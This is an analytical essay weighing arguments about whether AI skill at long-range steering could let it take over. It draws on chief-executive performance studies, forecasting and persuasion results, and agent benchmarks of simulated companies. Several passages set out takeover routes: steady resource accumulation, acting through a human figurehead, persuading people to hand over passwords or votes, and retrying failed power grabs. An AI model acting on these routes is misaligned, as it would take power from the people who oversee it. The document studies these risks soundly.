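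One commenter doubted that the adviser would leave the human in charge. Jeff Bezos might read a thousand pages of heavily condensed reports about Amazon in a day, while an AI could study the records of every customer's clicks, taking in, the commenter guessed, some 30 million times as much. A human chief executive could delegate this analysis to short-horizon AIs, but someone would still have to combine the results. If combining them takes judgement, an AI that can absorb far more of them should do it better. If it doesn't, the AIs have already determined the strategy and the human is only nominally in charge.

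Barak answered a similar challenge by saying that people choose leaders largely because they trust them to share their interests, so an AI would have to be much better than a human candidate to get the job. This is a reason to expect human bosses for some time, but not a reason to think humans would use authority better. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, pointed out that an AI could run things through a human figurehead, and that plenty of people would volunteer if it made them rich.

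### How quickly forecasts decay

Barak and Edelman first claim that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as horizons lengthen. Sophisticated weather models beat simple rules by a wide margin over a few days, but the advantage shrinks over longer periods until even the best model does no better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect much the same in economics and politics. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions that nobody can answer, and to work on the ones in between.

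The mathematics of chaos shows how severe this limit could be. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every three days. If the error at the start is e₀, then after t days it is

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/3).

The forecast remains useful until the error reaches some limit L, so it lasts

T = 3 × log₂(L/e₀) days.

With the error doubling every three days, a person whose starting error is one sixteenth of the limit can forecast 12 days ahead, because the error reaches the limit after four doublings. An AI whose starting error is 1,000 times smaller gains almost ten more doublings, or about 30 days, so its forecast lasts about 42 days. Making the error another 1,000 times smaller adds only another 30 days. To forecast a year ahead, the AI would need a starting error about 10³⁵ times smaller than the person's.

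The three-day figure is only an illustration. Barak and Edelman give no rate, and they say they don't mean that companies or countries are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. The rate matters a great deal. If errors about some social trend double every three years, the same thousandfold improvement extends the forecast by thirty years. Some things can be predicted much further ahead. One commenter observed that astronomers can say how many billions of years the sun has left.

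A modest gain in foresight may also be enough to win. The same commenter noted that an army able to forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy could have a major advantage, and that people can make a fortune from slightly better predictions of asset prices. The extra 30 days in the example would help a general greatly, even though they are useless for planning the next decade.

Barak and Edelman also support their claim with evidence about people, mainly that Swedish chief executives score only moderately above average on army tests of cognitive ability. Christiano thought this evidence was the weakest part of the essay, and Edelman agreed that it might be.

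### Steering without a long forecast

A more basic problem is that Barak and Edelman's argument concerns prediction, while the danger comes from steering. A sailor can cross an ocean without knowing next week's wind, because she can check the wind each morning and adjust the sails. Similarly, one commenter described an AI that writes a long-term plan, carries out the first step, looks at the result and writes a new plan.

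In the chaos example, an agent that can take new measurements and act on them doesn't need a forecast for the whole project. If a person with a starting error of one sixteenth of the limit measures again every three days, the error never exceeds one eighth of the limit, however long the project lasts.

This greatly weakens the chaos argument against long-range steering. It gives less support to the claim that an AI would steer much better than people, since people can also observe and correct. An AI might do so faster. At the same rate of growth, an error becomes about five times as large in a week but only 1 per cent larger in an hour, so an agent that checks hourly can stay much closer to its course than a committee that meets weekly. But checking and reacting are short-horizon tasks, and people could have AIs do them. The all-AI firm's advantage would then depend on whether its rival's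 managers insisted on approving each correction.

Kosoy raised a separate objection about chaos, which makes a system's details unpredictable. The usual mathematical result, that every starting point eventually leads to the same long-run pattern, applies to systems that stay within fixed bounds, but wealth and technology have been growing for centuries and are nowhere near a ceiling. If two companies start equal and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other grows by 5 per cent, the first will be about four times as large after thirty years, even if nobody could have predicted either company's results in year 17. The effect of early gains lasts because the company can reinvest them.

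Barak replied that one can separate the predictable growth from the chaotic part. He thought that simple rules capture the growth about as well as possible, and that noise hurts complicated rules more, so simple ones do better in the long run. Kosoy disagreed, saying that the world contains slow processes as well as fast ones, and that a planner can start with the slow ones and work back to what it should do today.

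Barak may be right that the best long-range strategies are simple, but a simple strategy could be enough for a takeover. He defined a purely long-term strategy as one that progress on short-term measures can't explain, and acquiring money, computers and access is progress on such measures. The commenter who described the replanning AI concluded that an AI that can't see far ahead has good reason to gather resources that would be useful whatever happens. This might not alarm anyone, since ordinary businesses do the same. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt an intricate twenty-year plot, but a much weaker reason to doubt a takeover through steady accumulation.

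Barak answered that an AI no better than people at long-range planning would be one more power-seeker in a world that already has many. He has since joined OpenAI, and in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) he argued that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. The two sides were closer than the essay's title suggests. Christiano also thought a takeover was less likely than not, and put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent. Edelman agreed that the essay should lower some people's estimates of the danger but does not rule it out.

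### Extracting safe parts, and limits to self-improvement

The second claim is that engineers may be able to extract useful short-horizon parts from a long-horizon system. If they could, people opposing a rogue AI would also have access to its best abilities. Barak and Edelman point to chess, where ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, helped improve Stockfish. They add that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Physicists took decades to discover quantum mechanics, and undergraduates now learn it in a few terms, so an AI might be able to explain a discovery to people who could never have made it.

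Christiano thought extraction had proved extremely difficult so far, and he didn't consider the chess case a success. Edelman accepted that it would probably be very hard. Explanation also helps only when somebody can check the result. An undergraduate can check a derivation, but a strategy with no short explanation is still hard to check after the AI describes it, which is why Barak and Edelman distrust the AI CEO.

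Their third claim is that an AI might not be able to improve itself much without more hardware. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it. If these set hard limits, an AI couldn't make itself much more capable just by rewriting its own code. The extra hardware it needed would take time to build and be difficult to hide.

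But a scaling law describes what one method achieves with a given amount of computing, and researchers keep finding better methods. Christiano conservatively guessed that doubling the research effort cuts the computing needed for the same performance by a factor of four. After three doublings, the same computers would do the work of 64 times as many. Edelman noted that better designs seem mostly to cut the computing needed by a fixed factor without making the scaling curve steeper. That is compatible with Christiano's estimate. Christiano agreed that the returns would shrink eventually, but neither had evidence that the limit is close.

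### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make a more recent argument that doesn't depend on chaos. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without behaving like a separate species. They argue that the property to watch is power, defined as "the ability to modify one's environment", and that intelligence is only one of the things that contribute to it.

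Narayanan and Kapoor don't think there is a useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. Humans have always become more capable by making tools, so comparing AI with an unaided human brain does little to help us predict who will be in control. This argument is close to Barak and Edelman's contest between the two firms, but it goes further because it would still apply to an excellent long-range planner that lacked the authority to carry out its plans.

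*Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a newsletter essay, describes how Narayanan and Kapoor contrast two accounts of the path to disaster. In both, greater capability leads to greater power, which then leads to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to treat the first step as more or less automatic, so they concentrate on preventing the second by trying to make powerful systems safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would interrupt the first step by using institutions, incentives and regulation to decide which capable systems receive power.

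Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a good steerer can gain power for itself, as the person with a computer does in *Steering systems*. Capability and power are therefore separate only if an AI can't use its existing access to gain more. The newsletter also predicts that profit and the race between the United States and China will weaken the obstacles to adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor later stressed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Their view is compatible with AI changing a lot, but it commits them to two testable predictions. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple software. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own interest.

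### Forecasting geopolitical events

According to the summary in Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, both predictions rest on the idea that many tasks have a high "irreducible error", which no amount of skill removes. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning. On average, a perfect forecaster, who says 70 per cent, scores 0.21, and a forecaster who says 60 per cent scores 0.22, only 0.01 worse.

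But how much error is irreducible depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose that among the candidates who appear to have a 70 per cent chance, two thirds really have a 95 per cent chance and the rest have a 20 per cent chance. An AI that could tell them apart, perhaps by reading every local newspaper, would score 0.085 on average. The supposed floor of 0.21 applies only to forecasters who rely on the polls. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore requires both that the world is partly random and that trained people already use most of the information that matters.

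The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with people on ForecastBench, a test of questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In October 2025 it reported Brier scores, adjusted for question difficulty, of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 0.101 for the best language model, GPT-4.5. The institute extended the trend in a straight line and estimated that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

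These results agreed with the prediction when they appeared, but the models tested are now old, and the trend was against the prediction. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, claims that events have falsified, or soon will falsify, their predictions about forecasting and persuasion. The forecasting prediction is that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, so a lasting tie wouldn't falsify it. A lasting tie is what one would expect if both were close to the lowest achievable error. The prediction fails if the models reach the superforecasters' score and keep improving.

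ForecastBench also doesn't quite test the prediction as worded. Many of its questions are about data series such as share prices and economic statistics, on which a model may do well without understanding politics. A proper test would use only geopolitical questions and compare AI with teams of trained forecasters who have simple software. Narayanan and Kapoor also didn't say how large a lead would count as meaningful. With scores this low, a difference of 0.01 might matter to a hedge fund but not to a foreign minister.

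### Persuading people

Barak and Edelman were sceptical about superhuman persuasion too. They observed that anyone who has tried to get a bone from a dog or a toy from a child knows that being cleverer helps only so much. One commenter replied that people are much better at getting a bone from a dog than another dog would be, because they can distract it or offer it something it wants more. Another said that good persuaders work out what the other person's view is based on and address that, which is difficult but easier with more intelligence.

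*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports experiments comparing AI with human experts. The AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

This is strong evidence against the idea that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion because irreducible error leaves little room for improvement. Debate champions and canvassers are about as well trained as persuaders get, and the AI's almost threefold advantage over them is hard to dismiss as marginal.

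It doesn't refute the prediction as worded, which concerns persuading people to act against their own interest. Changing one's mind after a debate usually requires no sacrifice. The canvassing result comes closer because donating costs money, but donors may be glad to have given. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this point about an earlier experiment in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, noting that people often donate voluntarily.

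However, the wording leaves out much of what an AI would need from people. Someone who gives an AI agent a password, a contract or a vote may believe that doing so is in their interest, or may not think about it. An AI much better than a professional at winning consent could gain access without persuading anyone to do something they recognised as harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on institutions to stop capable systems from becoming powerful, and institutions consist of people whom an AI could try to persuade.

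## What company executives show about steering

A chief executive tries to steer a large organisation toward a chosen outcome over several years, in conditions nobody can fully predict. Few people come closer to the broad steering that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. If companies do much better under some chief executives than others, skill at long-range steering probably matters, and an AI with more of it could have a large advantage. Barak and Edelman have a stronger case for doubting that advantage if the choice of chief executive makes little difference. But thousands of people make decisions in a large company, so the chief executive may not do most of the steering.

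### Who steers a company?

In the comments on Max H's LessWrong post *Aligned foundation models don't imply aligned systems*, a reader compared a badly behaved system made of well-behaved AI models to a company that acts against its customers even though every employee means to serve them. Max H accepted the comparison but disliked using companies as a model of superintelligence, because he thinks they are poor at pursuing any precise outcome. In the terms of *Steering systems*, a company has a large initial action set, but he thinks a single chief executive choosing the key actions would steer better than the organisation as a whole.

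A critic replied that large numbers of people do most of a company's steering by trying things, doing more of what works and dropping the rest. In the critic's view, plans don't determine most of what a company does, whether they are in a document or in the chief executive's head.

The critic's example was an imaginary gym chain that gets about half its revenue from members who no longer come. Anyone who wants to cancel has to get through a maze of telephone menus, though nobody designed the menus to prevent cancellations. The chief executive first sets a target for customer-service time per membership. Staff whose bonuses depend on it add a simple menu, then test which options save the most time. The chief executive also sets a target for cancellations, so staff tend to reverse menu changes that increase them. After many rounds of changes, the menu is deep and baffling. The critic thinks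 it prevents more cancellations for the money than any plan the chief executive would have thought of.

Max H answered that an unscrupulous executive could easily think of such a menu, and that companies often use tricks like this deliberately. Executives who know what they want can skip much of the testing. But the critic had worked at a startup where a founder copied other companies' tricks for getting money out of customers. A few worked, but most drove customers away and earned very little.

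A rough calculation shows when planning beats experiment. Suppose the value of ideas follows a bell curve. A company that tries ten ideas and keeps the best will get one about 1.5 standard deviations above average. A planner instead considers 1,000 ideas without trying any, and picks the one that looks best. The best of 1,000 is typically 3.2 standard deviations above average, but if the planner's judgements correlate at only 0.4 with the ideas' true value, the chosen idea will average 0.4 × 3.2, or about 1.3, and the company does better. If the correlation is 0.8, the planner's choice will average about 2.6, and the company would have to try more than 100 ideas to match it. An AI that predicted much better than people could therefore rely more on planning than companies do now.

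Experiments also have to be cheap and reversible. A gym can test a menu on a few hundred callers, but it can't try out mergers with ten rivals before choosing one.

By the end, the two held fairly similar views. Max H pointed out that somebody has to hire all these people and tell them to experiment, and that thinking explicitly about a company's strategy should at least do no harm if someone does it well and at the right level of generality. The critic agreed, but thought the claim depended heavily on that condition. He or she concluded that companies are far better than individuals at reaching outcomes in which the company controls a lot of resources, but worse at reaching arbitrary outcomes.

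That conclusion is less reassuring than it may sound, because instrumental convergence predicts that many different AIs would seek resources. A large group of AI agents could become powerful through trial and selection, even if none of them was a good long-range planner. The gym also shows that an executive's choice of targets can lead to an outcome that nobody chose.

### Holding a course

In Ribbonfarm's *CEOs Don't Steer* (2017), the consultant Venkatesh Rao argues that chief executives mostly keep the company on course. When a decision requires steering, a good chief executive delegates it to a subordinate who knows the area, or hires someone who does. The remaining decisions are mostly about speed, and occasionally about buying or dropping part of the business. Now and then the world changes in a way that falls outside everyone's job, and the company has to reimagine itself. Rao thinks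 companies usually do this only when a new chief executive takes over or a rival captures the market.

Rao estimates that this decision-making is about a tenth of the job. The rest is keeping up the company's energy and repeating a few simple beliefs, such as "software is eating the world", until everyone shares them. The essay is partly a parody of business writing, though Rao says he basically believes it. He also concedes that all chief executives steer a little, and that those at startups steer more than those at big companies.

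Paraphrasing a book by Andy Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, the blog apenwarr similarly says that an executive's job is to define and enforce the company's values and to ratify good decisions that others make. It adds that executives in a very large company will always be the least informed people in the room.

Rao uses "steer" to mean changing direction. Yudkowsky and Soares use it more broadly, so that a sailor who keeps a boat on course in a crosswind is steering the whole time. One of Rao's readers offered Netflix's move from mailing DVDs to streaming under Reed Hastings as a counterexample. Another reader replied that Hastings may always have wanted to make films easier to get, in which case he never changed direction. That reply defends Rao's claim, but it also describes a leader who kept the same goal and found a new way to reach it when the technology changed, which is steering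 in the broader sense that matters for AI risk.

Rao's essay is therefore better evidence of how companies divide the work of steering than of whether anyone does it. The chief executive chooses a goal and guards against distractions from it, while other people work out much of how to reach it. The gym's chief executive likewise set targets and left the menu to the staff.

### The CEO effect

The CEO effect is the share of the differences in company performance that researchers attribute to who the chief executive is. To estimate it, they take the yearly profits of many companies and work out how much of the variation is associated with the year, the industry and the company. If a company's results stay above or below what these factors predict for as long as one person is in charge, the difference counts towards the CEO effect.

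For example, suppose a company would normally earn a return of 6 per cent. If it earns 8 per cent every year under one chief executive and 4 per cent every year under the next, the gap counts towards the CEO effect. If it jumps between 4 and 8 per cent under both, the variation remains unexplained.

Chief executives' effect on company performance seems to have grown. *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?* (Quigley and Hambrick, 2015) studied 1,015 American companies and 2,732 chief executives between 1950 and 2009. By the most common method, chief executives accounted for 4.1 per cent of the variation in return on sales (profit divided by revenue) in the first twenty years, 10.9 per cent in the next twenty and 16.2 per cent in the last twenty. The effect also grew on two other measures of performance. Over the same period, the share of return on sales explained by a company's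 industry fell from 38.7 per cent to 3.7 per cent.

An effect can look smaller than it is when stated as a percentage of variation. In the last period, return on sales had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. The square root of 0.162 is about 0.4, so an effect of 16.2 per cent means that a chief executive one standard deviation better than average is associated with roughly five extra points of return on sales. The same calculation for the first period gives less than one point.

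The CEO effect only compares chief executives with one another, so it doesn't measure what would happen if nobody steered. If every pilot landed safely, the "pilot effect" on landings would be zero, but passengers would still need pilots. A large effect can also come as much from terrible executives as from brilliant ones.

An executive's effect on a company also depends on how much freedom the executive has. Quigley and Hambrick cite earlier studies that found a much larger effect in the United States than in Japan, and a larger one in fast-growing industries than in slow-growing ones. The same person might therefore make a big difference in one job and hardly any in another. The growth in the effect since 1950 could mean that boards gave chief executives more power, even if the executives were no better at using it.

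### How chance can look like leadership

In 2014 the management researcher Markus Fitza showed that much of the CEO effect could be luck. Quigley and Graffin describe his test in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* (2017). Fitza first measured an effect of 17.7 per cent in real data. He then replaced every company's yearly profit with a random number, while keeping the records of who ran which company and when. No chief executive could have influenced these numbers, yet the method still found an average CEO effect of 13.3 per cent. Fitza concluded that only about 4 or 5 per cent could clearly be distinguished from chance.

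Random numbers produce a CEO effect because tenures are short. Good and bad luck don't balance out exactly over a few years, so some executives will have above-average results by chance. If yearly luck has variance σ² and each year is independent, the average over n years has variance

σ²/n.

If company results varied purely at random from year to year and each executive served five years, the average results for each tenure would have a fifth of the variance of the yearly results. A researcher who credited each executive with their average would therefore attribute 20 per cent of the variance in yearly results to CEOs, even though they had no effect.

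Quigley and Graffin repeated the experiment with 3,627 chief executives and 20,348 company-years, or about 5.6 years per executive. The formula predicts an effect of 1/5.6, or about 18 per cent, which is what they found when they entered the executives into the calculation first. Researchers usually enter them last, after differences between companies have accounted for some of the noise. There were 1,399 companies, which leaves 3,627 − 1,399 = 2,228 independent differences between executives. Dividing that by 20,348 predicts an effect of about 11 per cent, which also matches the simulation.

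Their results for return on assets (profit divided by what the company owns) depended heavily on the method:

| Method | CEO effect, real profits | CEO effect, random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Executives entered first | 52.8% | 18.0% |
| Executives entered last | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Executives entered last, corrected for the number of variables | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

A multilevel model groups executives within companies and companies within industries, and it allows for averages over a few years being unreliable. Quigley and Graffin argue that the 21.8 per cent executive effect it finds in real profits can't be a statistical artefact, because it finds almost no executive effect in random numbers.

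They are right that Fitza subtracted too much. His random numbers contained only noise, whereas companies, industries and executives explain over half of the variation in real profits, so noise can create less of a false effect in the real data. Their correction for the number of variables removes 5 points from the CEO effect, not 13.

But this deals only with luck that is independent from year to year, as both the random numbers and the multilevel model assume. Real luck can last for years. Quigley and Graffin themselves give the example of Mary Barra, who became head of General Motors and inherited a recall of faulty ignition switches. A new chief executive may also benefit from a product that a predecessor developed. Suppose each year's luck correlates at 0.5 with the previous year's. A five-year average then keeps about 45 per cent of the variance of a single year's luck, instead of 20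 per cent, and a multilevel model that assumes independent years will attribute some of that to the executive.

Quigley and Graffin admit that they haven't ruled out luck, but they expect it to cancel out over many executives, since it can hide a good performance as easily as create one. Luck would cancel out in an average, but the CEO effect measures how much results vary between executives, and luck adds to that variation. Suppose half of all executives add one point to profits and half subtract one, so that the variance is 1. If luck independently adds or subtracts another point over each tenure, the equally likely totals are +2, 0, 0 and −2. The variance is now 2, so luck has doubled the apparent effect of leadership even though it averages zero.

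Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that with more realistic assumptions about chance, leadership is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method one uses. The objection doesn't need a claim that strong. The studies show that company results differ between tenures by more than independent yearly luck would produce, but they can't determine how much of the difference the executives caused.

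Chance may also account for some of the effect's growth since 1950. Shorter tenures would have exaggerated the growth, but Quigley and Hambrick observed their executives for about 5.4, 5.9 and 5.2 years on average in the three periods, so tenure length can't explain much. The unexplained variation in return on sales grew from 12 per cent to 45 per cent, so noise could have inflated the later figures more. Their multilevel model, which is less affected by independent noise, still shows the effect rising from 8.6 per cent to 26.4 per cent. The effect therefore seems likely to have grown somewhat, unless long-lasting luck has also become more important.

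### When leaders move, fall ill or die

Economists have used changes in leadership to separate a leader's effect from the organisation's. In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed top managers who moved from one large American company to another. They found that managers who favoured acquisitions or borrowing at one company tended to do so at the next. Some managers were also associated with better company performance than others.

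This is evidence that part of what an executive does comes from the person rather than the company. But a board that has already decided to cut costs will probably look for a cost-cutter, so the company might have changed course under someone else too. Managers who move between large companies are also an unusual group, and they can have habits without being skilled.

Studying illness is closer to running an experiment, because a board doesn't choose when its chief executive goes into hospital. Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon, in *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), looked at hospital stays among the chief executives of Danish companies. Profitability fell when the chief executive was in hospital, but there was no similar effect when other senior executives were. The fall was larger in growing companies and in industries that depend on skilled staff.

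Because the study compares the same company under the same chief executive, the result can't be explained by which companies hire which executives. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that chief executives are only figureheads. But a hospital stay mainly shows what happens when the chief executive isn't there to make decisions and settle disputes. It can't show whether their ten-year strategy was any good, and long-term strategy is the ability Barak and Edelman doubt.

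National leaders have longer time horizons and larger organisations than company executives. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of such deaths shouldn't depend on how the economy is doing. Economic growth changed more after these deaths than one would expect by chance. The effect was strong in autocracies and hard to find in democracies, where other people and institutions limit what a leader can do.

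These results are better evidence of causation than the CEO effect, and they also suggest that a leader's influence depends greatly on how much power the leader has. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who want institutions to limit the power that capable AI receives, but it is less reassuring about an AI that already has an autocrat's authority. The results also don't show that the leaders who made a difference were good at steering, since a dictator can change a country's growth rate by wrecking its economy, which takes power but little foresight.

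### What Swedish test scores show

If leaders matter, does intelligence make them better at leading? Barak and Edelman try to answer this with scores from the tests that Swedish men took on entering the army. They took the figures from Dal Bó and colleagues, who compared people in several prominent occupations. The average for all men is about 5, and the standard deviation is about 2:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
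|---|---|---|---|
| CEOs, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| CEOs, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| CEOs, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors score higher on cognitive tests than the heads of large companies but earn about a third as much. Barak and Edelman treat these scores as an approximate measure of people's ability to process large amounts of information quickly, which they think will be AI's main advantage. If this ability were the key to leading a company or a country, they argue, leaders should come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average. They accept that companies might do better with cleverer chief executives, but they find it implausible that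 companies would pay so much and repeatedly fail to hire them.

Paul Christiano gave several reasons to doubt this inference. The executives are quite clever, even if they aren't at the extreme. There are many kinds of cognitive ability, which correlate only modestly, so the best person at one is seldom the best at another. Experience also matters a great deal, and companies don't always choose the person who would perform best. He thought chief executives' high pay, above-average scores and ability to move between companies were, if anything, evidence that their cognitive ability has major effects.

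The arithmetic of selection supports his main point. Suppose a company picks the best of 1,000 candidates, judged on everything that makes a good chief executive. On average, the winner will score about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean on that combined measure. If the army test correlates with it at 0.25, the winner's average test score will be only 0.25 × 3.2 = 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, which is close to the Swedish figure for large companies. We would therefore expect a moderate average score if intelligence were one of several things that mattered.

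The comparison with doctors is also flawed because medical schools choose students largely for their academic results, so doctors would score well on tests even if their work required no more intelligence than running a company. The army test also has a top score of 9, about two standard deviations above average, so it could never have shown a group average three standard deviations above. But the heads of large companies as a group score well below 9, so the results still count against the idea that companies recruit their leaders from the very top of the scale.

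Chief executives' scores also rise with the size of the company, from 0.4 to 0.85 standard deviations above average. Barak and Edelman claim that intelligence matters less in jobs that involve longer plans and more people. If they were right, one might expect scores to fall as companies get larger. This is only weak evidence against their claim, though, because large companies may have more applicants to choose from.

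They also doubt that leadership is a stable talent that people can take from job to job. Steve Jobs had very different results at Apple and at NeXT, the computer company he founded between his two periods at Apple. Bertrand and Schoar's finding that managers take their habits with them counts somewhat against this view.

The scores can't show what would happen far outside the human range. A correlation of 0.25 might seem small among people who differ by one or two standard deviations. But if the same relationship held for a system ten standard deviations above average, it would score 2.5 standard deviations above average on the combined measure, about as high as the best of 100 human candidates. Nobody knows whether the relationship would hold. Barak and Edelman's argument from chaos is a reason to expect it to level off, but that argument can't be tested with the Swedish data.

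### How an AI executive would differ

An AI would also differ from a human chief executive in ways that have little to do with intelligence. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues that people overlook the collective advantages AI workers would have from being digital. A company with one brilliant AI engineer could make as many copies as its computers could run, each with the knowledge that took the original years to acquire. Patel imagines an AI version of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, with copies taking part in decisions throughout the company.

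Copying an AI executive would remove one of the tightest limits on human executives, their attention. A chief executive who works 60 hours a week in a company of 100,000 people has about two seconds a week for each employee. A thousand copies working the same hours would have 36 minutes for each. They could read the reports that a human executive sees only in summary, and wouldn't have to know less than everyone else in a meeting.

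Copies could also reduce the loss of meaning as orders pass down a company. One of Rao's readers compared a chief executive to someone pushing on the short end of a lever, with three to five layers of managers who each treat instructions with some skepticism. Sloan's *Cybernetic CEO* quotes a prediction that AI agents will greatly reduce this problem, because they won't misunderstand orders or carry them out half-heartedly as managers might. If each of four layers preserves 80 per cent of what the chief executive meant, only 41 per cent reaches the bottom, compared with 96 per cent if each preserves 99 per cent. The prediction assumes that agents follow instructions reliably, which people worried about loss of control dispute.

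Rao thinks a leader's beliefs have to be simple partly so that every employee can remember a rough version of them. An AI executive could give its copies a complicated plan in full. The copies could also share what they learned. If one found out in the morning that a supplier was unreliable, the others could know by the afternoon. In a human company, that knowledge may stay in one office or be lost when the person who has it leaves.

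But if success comes mostly from trial and selection, as Max H's critic believes, copying has a drawback, because copies of the same system will tend to have similar ideas. In the earlier example, the best of 100 independent ideas is about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the values of the copies' ideas correlate at 0.75, the best of 100 is only about 1.25 above average, which is worse than the best of ten independent ideas. Rao makes the related point that employees who always ask what the chief executive would do also inherit the chief executive's blind spots. An AI company could avoid this by using several different models, but they would be harder to coordinate than copies.

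Yudkowsky's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that even a large company isn't a good model of a superintelligence. Companies far outperform individuals on work they can divide among many people. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had taken up the board game Go in 2010, it would probably have played about as well as its best player, because nobody knows how to combine many people's judgement into a much better move. In 1999 Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. Companies also think no faster than the people in them, and outsiders can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following.

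If he is right, the record of companies reflects how hard it is to combine human minds, and an AI that thought faster or more deeply could do much better. But his example also suggests a limit to what Patel's copies could do, since a thousand copies of a mediocre Go player are still unlikely to beat a champion. Copying would help most with supervising details and running experiments, and less with choosing a strategy that has to last ten years. An AI company might therefore beat its rivals by managing people and projects better, without planning much further ahead.

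It might not even need to manage them better. Arbital's *The steering problem* suggests that people could probably use machines with human cognitive abilities to design autonomous corporations that maximised growth very well. If the machines were cheaper than people, these corporations could displace conventional ones. This would not require a superhuman executive, and Max H's critic thinks companies already pursue growth well.

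Human executives also start with authority that an AI lacks. Employees follow a chief executive's instructions, banks accept the company's signature and courts enforce its contracts. An AI has only the authority that people delegate to it, which can be as narrow as permission to order parts up to a fixed price. But human approval slows the work, so companies will be tempted to grant much broader authority.

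The law also holds human executives to account. Boards can dismiss chief executives, shareholders can sue them, and courts can imprison them for fraud. These threats work partly because executives have careers and lives outside the company to lose. None of the threats would obviously deter an AI, although its owners could still face penalties for what it did. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to be human, but they can still approve whatever an AI recommends.

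## How AI agents perform when they run simulated companies

Researchers can test how well an AI would steer a company by giving a simulated one to an AI agent, a language model that acts by using software tools, and measuring how much money the agent makes. The best agents of 2026 have made large profits over hundreds of simulated days, but they have also often gone bankrupt. In one demanding test, following a short list of fixed rules made more money than any of the agents did.

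### A startup with hidden customers

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts agents in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. NovaMind starts with $1 million and no customers. The agent tries to have as much cash as possible after 500 simulated days, and the company goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero.

The agent has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers. It uses them by writing programs, and it can search a database of the company's records. At the start of each simulated week, the test software clears the agent's working memory, leaving only its instructions and a file of notes that the agent can edit.

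The agent can't see what customers want. Each customer belongs to one of 26 groups and has a personal budget and personal standards. If Q is the quality a customer perceives and R(C) is the lowest quality that customer would accept at price C, the customer subscribes only when the price is within budget and

Q ≥ R(C).

R, the quality a customer requires, rises with the price. Suppose a customer would accept a quality of 5 at $12 a month but want 8 at $25. A product with a quality of 6 would keep that customer at $12 but lose them at $25. The customer would cancel only when the next monthly bill came, so an agent that raised its prices might take weeks to discover the mistake. Unhappy customers also damage the company's reputation, so fewer new customers sign up.

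NovaMind also has a competitor, whose improvements make customers expect more from NovaMind. The competitor can copy between 20 and 50 per cent of the agent's general improvements. If the agent has raised quality by ten points, the competitor's next release could raise expectations by two to five. Improvements aimed at one group of customers are harder to copy.

Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. Only three models finished even their best run with more than the original $1 million, and four went bankrupt every time. The table shows some of the results, along with those of the fixed rules:

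| | Final cash, best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.07 million | 1 |
| Fixed rules | $15.76 million | – |

Looking only at the best run makes an unreliable agent look good. Sol's other two companies failed around day 190, so its average over the three runs was about $3.8 million, counting a bankrupt company as zero. An investor would care about that average, but the best run could matter more to someone worried about dangerous AI, because an agent that succeeds one time in three has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. That figure assumes the agent can keep trying, however, and a failed attempt to take power would probably make people more watchful.

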